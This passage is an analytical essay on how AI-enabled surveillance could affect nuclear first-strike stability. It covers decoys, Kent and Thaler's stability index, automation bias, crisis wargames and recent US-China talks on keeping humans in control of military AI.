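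The hider also has trouble knowing whether its deception works. Lin is right that it can test countermeasures on its own forces, but it needs sensors like its rival's to do this well. North Korea cannot see its own decoys the way the best American radar satellites would. It might buy commercial radar images of its bases, which would be a useful but incomplete check. The United States can build copies of North Korean launchers and decoys and test its sensors on them in secret, but it could not be sure the results would hold in a war, because North Korea might use something different. Geist and Blumenthal quote Bracken's warning that deception is "hard to prove", and this applies to both sides.

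If the attacker learns to recognize one decoy, it may recognize them all. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that all of B's 380 decoys fool A and a 20 percent chance that none do. The chance that none of B's launchers survives is then about 7 percent, compared with 36 percent without decoys. The chance that at least five survive is about 80 percent, compared with 0.3 percent without decoys and 95 percent before A acquired AI.

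A would probably not start a nuclear war if it had only a 7 percent chance of escaping retaliation. But B would have a 20 percent chance of losing nearly everything, and it could not be confident in that estimate. Its 80 percent chance of keeping at least five launchers also falls short of Healey's 95 percent.

A could also use decoys but would gain little, because B's 20 missiles already threaten so few of A's 200 launchers. Deception therefore narrows the gap in security even if both states are equally good at it. It does not make them equally secure, because A would be safe if its deception failed and B would not. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. B's decoys might protect it from a deliberate attack but still leave it worried enough to adopt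 AI in these ways.

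## Whether an even balance would be stable

Two nuclear-armed rivals could be evenly matched because neither can find the other's missiles, or because each can find and destroy nearly all of them. In the first case neither has much to gain from attacking, but in the second, whichever side strikes first might escape most of the retaliation. Rivals with equal tools and equal capabilities could be in either position, so narrowing the gap between them does not necessarily make war less likely.

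### Measuring the temptation to strike first

In *First-Strike Stability* (RAND, 1989), Glenn Kent and David Thaler turned RAND's earlier comparison of striking first and striking second into a single number. Kent, a retired Air Force general, later explained the reasoning in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. Analysts had usually compared attacking with keeping the peace, but Kent thought leaders in a deep crisis might no longer expect peace.

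Kent began by defining what a nuclear war would cost a state:

C = D + 0.3 × (1 − E)

where C is the cost, D is the share of what the state values that the war destroys, and E is the share of what its enemy values that the war destroys. The second part adds a penalty for damage the state fails to inflict. Kent gave this part less weight because a state cares more about its own losses, but the method works with other weights too. If each side lost 70 percent of what it valued, the cost to each would be 0.79.

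The stability index combines the costs to both sides:

S = (A₁ / A₂) × (B₁ / B₂)

where A₁ is state A's cost if it strikes first, A₂ is its cost if it strikes second, and B₁ and B₂ are the same costs for state B. The index is 1 if neither side gains anything by striking first, and 0 if either side could do so at no cost.

Each ratio also gives a rough threshold for attacking. Kent calculated the expected loss from waiting as the loss from striking second multiplied by the probability that the enemy will attack. If striking first means a loss of 90 and striking second a loss of 100, attacking looks better than waiting only when leaders think an enemy attack is more than 90 percent likely. If the loss from striking first is 20, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

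### Two even balances and an uneven one

The table compares three cases, with costs multiplied by 100.

| | A's cost, first / second | B's cost, first / second | Index | Chance of enemy attack that makes striking first look cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces hard to find | 90 / 100 | 90 / 100 | 0.81 | Over 90% for both |
| Both forces easy to find | 20 / 100 | 20 / 100 | 0.04 | Over 20% for both |
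| Only B's force easy to find | 20 / 100 | 90 / 100 | 0.18 | Over 20% for A, over 90% for B |

In each of the first two cases, the two sides are equally matched. By Kent's formula, the side that strikes first in the first case loses about 89 percent of what it values, and the other side loses about 97 percent. In the second case, the figures are about 12 and 74 percent. The second war would be less destructive but much more tempting to start. If A knows that B would attack if it saw a 20 percent chance of being attacked, A has more reason to suspect an attack, and B can reason the same way about A.

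*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) found a similar pattern in a simple bargaining game. When conflict causes small losses and moving first brings a large advantage, each side becomes more aggressive if it expects the other to be aggressive. Otherwise, each side tends to back down if it expects aggression. Partly for this reason, increasing the losses from conflict does not always make conflict less likely in the model.

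The uneven case is more stable than the case in which both forces are easy to find. B could even the balance in two ways. Acquiring sensors and weapons as good as A's would lower the index from 0.18 to 0.04, while learning to hide its launchers as well as A does would raise it to 0.81. B might prefer either change to its present position, but only hiding its launchers better would make both sides less tempted to attack.

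The same tracking software is much more dangerous when both sides put several warheads on each missile. Suppose A and its rival have 200 launchers each, and either side can destroy 95 percent of the launchers it attacks, using one warhead per launcher. If each missile carries a single warhead, an attacker has to fire all 200 missiles, and its victim still has ten left. If each carries four, the attacker needs only 50 missiles. It keeps 150 missiles with 600 warheads, while its victim has ten missiles with 40.

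Kent used the index to compare forces, not to measure how stable a particular balance was on its own. The index can also give a high score to an extremely unequal balance. Suppose strong defenses meant that a war would leave A worse off by 10 units if it struck first and 12 if it struck second, while B would be worse off by 100 either way. The index would be 0.83. Neither side would have much reason to strike first, but B would be at A's mercy and would have a strong reason to build more weapons. Such a balance could have first-strike stability without arms-race stability.

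Kent used missile defenses as an example of how equal equipment can have unequal effects. In one calculation, the United States and the Soviet Union could each intercept 3,800 warheads. If the United States struck first, the Soviet Union could retaliate with 7,000 warheads, of which 3,200 would get through. If the Soviet Union struck first, the United States would have only 3,800 warheads left, and the Soviet defenses could stop them all. Equal defenses therefore gave only the Soviet Union a strong reason to strike first, because it had more warheads that could destroy missile silos.

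Kent found that moderate defenses on both sides were the least stable, because they could not stop a full attack but might stop the weaker retaliation after a first strike. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defenses generally eroded stability when either superpower built them to compete with the other's missiles. Better tracking could make this worse by helping a first strike destroy more missiles, which would leave fewer for the defenses to stop.

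### How better analysis could make war more likely

Fear of losing its nuclear forces could push a government to use them sooner. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that AI-linked sensors might weaken a state's confidence in its submarines and mobile launchers enough to pressure it to strike first in a crisis. This could happen even if the sensors could not track those forces, as long as the threatened government believed they could.

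Calculations like Kent's also assume that leaders calmly weigh their likely losses. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, the RAND analyst Paul Davis (1989) thought that leaders might talk themselves into a first strike more out of desperation than calculation. If so, frightened leaders could attack well below the thresholds in the table.

Better surveillance could also make it less safe to disperse nuclear forces as a precaution. Kent calculated that sending submarines to sea and dispersing mobile missiles made the superpowers' forces more stable, because it reduced what either side could gain by striking first. Kent therefore recommended that leaders regard early dispersal as stabilizing, although many people think that putting nuclear forces on alert makes war more likely. But if an attacker can follow launchers from their garrisons,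 dispersal protects them less. Software that monitors every garrison would also detect the movement sooner, and a nervous rival might take it for preparation to attack.

A state that cannot rely on hiding its missiles may plan to launch them on warning of an attack. Horowitz adds that AI could speed up conventional war so much that leaders fear losing before they can decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They might then authorize commanders in advance to use them, which would preserve the threat of retaliation but also give more people the power to start a nuclear war.

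AI might detect missile launches faster and more accurately, but developers would have to train a warning system largely on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. Officers might also check its warnings less carefully. Suppose an old system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and officers wrongly accept one false alarm in 100. A new system produces one every fifty years, but officers trust it so much that they accept one in four. On average, they would then accept a false alarm once every 200 years instead of once every 1,000, even though the new system produces fewer false alarms.

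An attacker can be overconfident too. In the earlier thought experiment, A had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of B's 20 launchers, and so about a 36 percent chance of destroying them all. If A's leaders believed the chance for each launcher was 99 percent, they would put their chance of destroying all 20 at about 82 percent, more than double the true figure.

Arsenal growth is harder to judge. Kent found that adding weapons did not necessarily make a first strike more tempting if each side kept a large force that its rival could not target. Kent and colleagues found that merely reducing the superpowers' arsenals might reduce stability, because the types of weapons and their basing mattered more than the total number. More mobile launchers could therefore reassure B. Horowitz also suggests that larger arsenals might reduce a state's need for dangerous uses of AI. But B's rivals would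 see only that it had more missiles, and might build more of their own. For example, a Chinese buildup meant to offset American surveillance could also worry India, and an Indian response could worry Pakistan.

### How better analysis could make war less likely

The same technology could protect a state's ability to strike back. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI, if used properly, could improve early warning and make retaliatory forces more resilient. Horowitz notes that recognizing a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think before responding. That time could matter a great deal when a missile takes 14 minutes to arrive, but only if leaders used it to check the warning.

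Better information could also spare governments from planning for the worst case. If American planners cannot tell which of China's new silos hold armed missiles, they may plan as if all of them do. Better analysis might show that the threat is smaller and weaken the case for more American weapons, though an attacker would also learn which silos to ignore.

Arms control has the same problem. Image-recognition software could help inspectors count launchers and notice new construction, which is valuable now that New START has expired. But Kent's calculations led to the conclusion that a first strike would become less attractive if each side cheated on a treaty by hiding extra missiles, and each knew that the other had done so but not where the missiles were. The RAND team found this so shocking that it decided not to emphasize it. By this reasoning, a verification system that found every hidden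 missile could improve compliance but weaken deterrence.

The solution may be for states to reveal how many launchers they have, but not where those launchers would be in a crisis. The 1991 START treaty did something similar by letting each side ask the other to display a base's mobile launchers in the open, where satellites could count them. The launchers could then disperse again. AI could make such counts faster and more reliable, but a state that could track the launchers as they left would learn much more than the treaty intended.

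### Confidence in retaliation and the use of AI

Horowitz finds sensible arguments on both sides and too little evidence to decide between them, because militaries have barely begun to use modern AI in nuclear operations. The effect may also change over time, since people often misjudge how well a technology works.

In Horowitz's model, people may at first trust a new technology more than it deserves and stop looking for its mistakes, a habit known as automation bias. In 2003, operators of American Patriot air-defense systems relied on faulty identifications and shot down friendly aircraft. Accidents and disappointments can then produce a trust gap, in which people reject a technology that has become useful. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though better ones were available. With enough experience, people's trust may come to match the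 technology's actual performance.

Experiments support the first part of this account. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. People with the aid performed worse. They missed events it had not flagged and followed its advice even when other information, which was always accurate, contradicted it. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially likely to trust it too much. None of this research involved a decision to launch nuclear weapons, for which governments train people and build in many checks.

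Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious flaws. Slow progress could be safer because militaries would judge the technology unready. Very fast progress could also be safer if it fixed the flaws before deployment, although it might make enemy missiles easier to find.

How much risk a government accepts depends heavily on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that feels sure it could has little reason to let software launch weapons or to remove people from its warning system. The United States has been cautious. It promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and it chose a crewed design for its new B-21 bomber. Horowitz thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would find automation more tempting.

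Confidence in the second strike cannot be the whole explanation. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, including mobile missiles and submarines, yet it has announced an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's weaker conventional forces, which might make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Authoritarian leaders may also like automation because it reduces their dependence on soldiers who might disobey. But most militaries want close control over their most destructive weapons, so even an insecure government might hesitate to automate them.

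If Horowitz is right, equal capability could be more dangerous than Kent's index alone suggests. Two states that could each find the other's missiles would both feel insecure and be more tempted to automate warning or retaliation. Their automated systems might then react to each other faster than people could intervene. Parity based on secure forces would reduce that temptation, because neither state would need to take the risk.

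### What players did in wargames

A few researchers have used simulated crises to study how people respond to uncertain technology. The most relevant study, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, describes two games held in early 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised a fictional nuclear power, Green State, whose ally had a territorial dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State.

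CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same account of the crisis and the military balance. One group also received an estimate of how much Purple used AI compared with Green. The other group knew that Purple had AI but not how extensive it was or how Purple's leaders used it. Purple followed a script that made the crisis worse in each of three rounds.

In the first round, players chose from 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures, each graded from 1 to 6 by how much it might escalate the crisis. The average grade of the chosen measures did not differ significantly between the groups. But players who knew about Purple's AI chose measures with the mildest grade ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Grade 3 measures made up 60 percent of the choices of players who did not know about the AI and 36 percent of the choices of those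 who did. The players who did not know chose these measures partly to test how Purple would react.

Purple then attacked the ally's bases, and in the last round it launched widespread conventional strikes on targets including Green's intelligence satellites, warning radars and bomber bases. The two groups rated the risk of nuclear escalation similarly throughout. In the last round, however, the players who did not know about Purple's AI chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response. They hoped a strong response would make up for their lack of information and persuade Purple to stop.

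These results are weak evidence that AI has no effect on nuclear risk. With about 15 players in each group, only a large difference would have been statistically significant. The games also varied what players knew about Purple's AI, not how good it was, and the scenario gave both states a second-strike capability. No player had to decide what to do if a rival's AI might be able to find all of Green's missiles, the situation Kent and Horowitz would expect to be most dangerous. CSIS calls for more games, including some in which a rival has no AI or more of it.

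*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a much larger study by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, dealt with cyber weapons instead of AI. It used a wargame with 580 players to test how uncertainty and certainty about a technology affect decisions to attack or hold back. Fear of hidden cyber weaknesses gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Players who were confident in their own cyber weapons posed a greater danger, because they used them more aggressively against the rival's nuclear forces. If AI analysis has a similar effect, a state that believes it can find all of its rival's nuclear forces may be more dangerous than one that fears its own will be found.

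*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2024) describes a tabletop exercise in which participants trusted human advice more than AI advice. This looks more like Horowitz's trust gap than automation bias. But people may be more skeptical in an exercise about the risks of AI than after years of using a system that is nearly always right.

### When one side has the tools first

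An even balance would probably not arrive all at once. If both forces are hard to find at first, the index in the earlier example falls from 0.81 to 0.18 when A acquires tools that let it find B's launchers. Stability then depends more on whether B improves its concealment or copies A's tools than on how quickly B catches up in software.

A state that is falling behind might attack before its position gets worse. Such an attack is preventive because it is meant to stop a future danger, whereas a preemptive attack responds to an enemy attack that seems about to begin. A preventive nuclear attack would make little sense for B. If B would lose 90 by attacking now, and would lose 100 by waiting only if A eventually attacked, then B would have to think A more than 90 percent likely to attack before striking first reduced its expected loss. Even if B were certain that A would attack, striking first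 would reduce that loss by only 10.

Sabotage is more plausible because it would probably do B less harm. Suppose B could damage A's surveillance network at an expected harm to itself of 5 units, including the risk that A would retaliate, and this reduced the chance of a disarming strike from 15 to 5 percent. If such a strike would do B 100 units of harm, the sabotage would prevent an expected 10 units of harm and cause 5. B might be wrong about any of these numbers, especially those that depend on how A responds.

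Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain a decisive lead in AI, first with cyberattacks and possibly later with physical attacks on data centers. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". The threat of sabotage seems better suited to stopping the development of superintelligence than to stopping the analysis of satellite images, because that takes far less computing power. A rival would probably do more damage by attacking the satellites, drones or undersea sensors that supply the data, though that could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

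The leading state also has a reason to act early if its advantage will not last, and *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* predicted that technical leads in AI would not last. If A's losses in a nuclear war would be 20 now but 90 once B had protected its missiles, A's leaders would expect to lose less by attacking now if they thought a later nuclear war was more than about 22 percent likely. They would also have to trust the estimate of 20, which depends on surveillance that they have never tested in war.

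It is somewhat reassuring that the United States, the only nuclear-armed state from 1945 to 1949, did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. But it had few bombs in those years, and Soviet armies could have overrun much of Europe in response. A state with reliable tracking and thousands of accurate warheads would face a different choice, though it would still risk nuclear retaliation to prevent a war that might never happen.

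### What governments have agreed

China and the United States have started to discuss AI, but their agreements do not limit surveillance. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. France, Britain, the United States and China have all said they will not let AI make key nuclear decisions, according to Horowitz.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi both spoke of strategic stability. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by it. The White House emphasized fairness, reciprocity and a package of practical deals, while Beijing presented the phrase as a doctrine. Neither meaning has much to do with Kent's question of whether a state gains by striking first.

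More specific talks followed in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their descriptions were nearly identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and China used "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November.

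Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

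Human control could prevent a faulty program from launching missiles by itself, but it would not stop a president from ordering a disarming strike against launchers that AI had found, or reassure a government that feared such a strike. Horowitz also expects states with insecure second-strike forces to be less willing to promise human control, because an automatic response might be their best protection against an attack that killed their leaders.

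A channel for explaining incidents could also help. Horowitz proposes an agreement on autonomous systems modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which the United States and the Soviet Union shared information to keep naval encounters from escalating. If an uncrewed submarine followed a missile submarine by mistake, its owner could use the channel to explain. The other state might not believe the explanation, because outsiders cannot tell from a vessel's behavior whether its software malfunctioned or followed orders. Horowitz therefore expects the agreement to work better in peacetime than during a war.

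The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended technical standards for human involvement in nuclear processes and new crisis-management arrangements with China. CSIS suggested rules against attacking the parts of a rival's military network that process information and support decisions, because leaders who suddenly lost them might fear that a nuclear strike was coming. Some of these systems also help the rival find targets, so a state that promised to spare them would give up a way to protect its launchers.

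Limits on searching would deal more directly with the danger to hidden forces. The 1991 START treaty is a partial precedent, because it confined mobile missiles to small bases in normal times but let them disperse across deployment areas of up to 125,000 square kilometers. Rivals could go further by agreeing to keep drones or submarine-hunting ships out of specified areas. They could detect ships or aircraft entering an area much more easily than improvements to the software that analyzes satellite images of it.

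A leading state that accepted such limits would give up a military advantage, and it might refuse if it wanted to limit the damage from a nuclear war. Kent recognized this conflict between damage limitation and first-strike stability in the 1980s. The United States would have to decide whether making China or Russia more secure was worth losing some ability to destroy their missiles. North Korea would have less to offer in return, because its small force poses little threat to American missiles.
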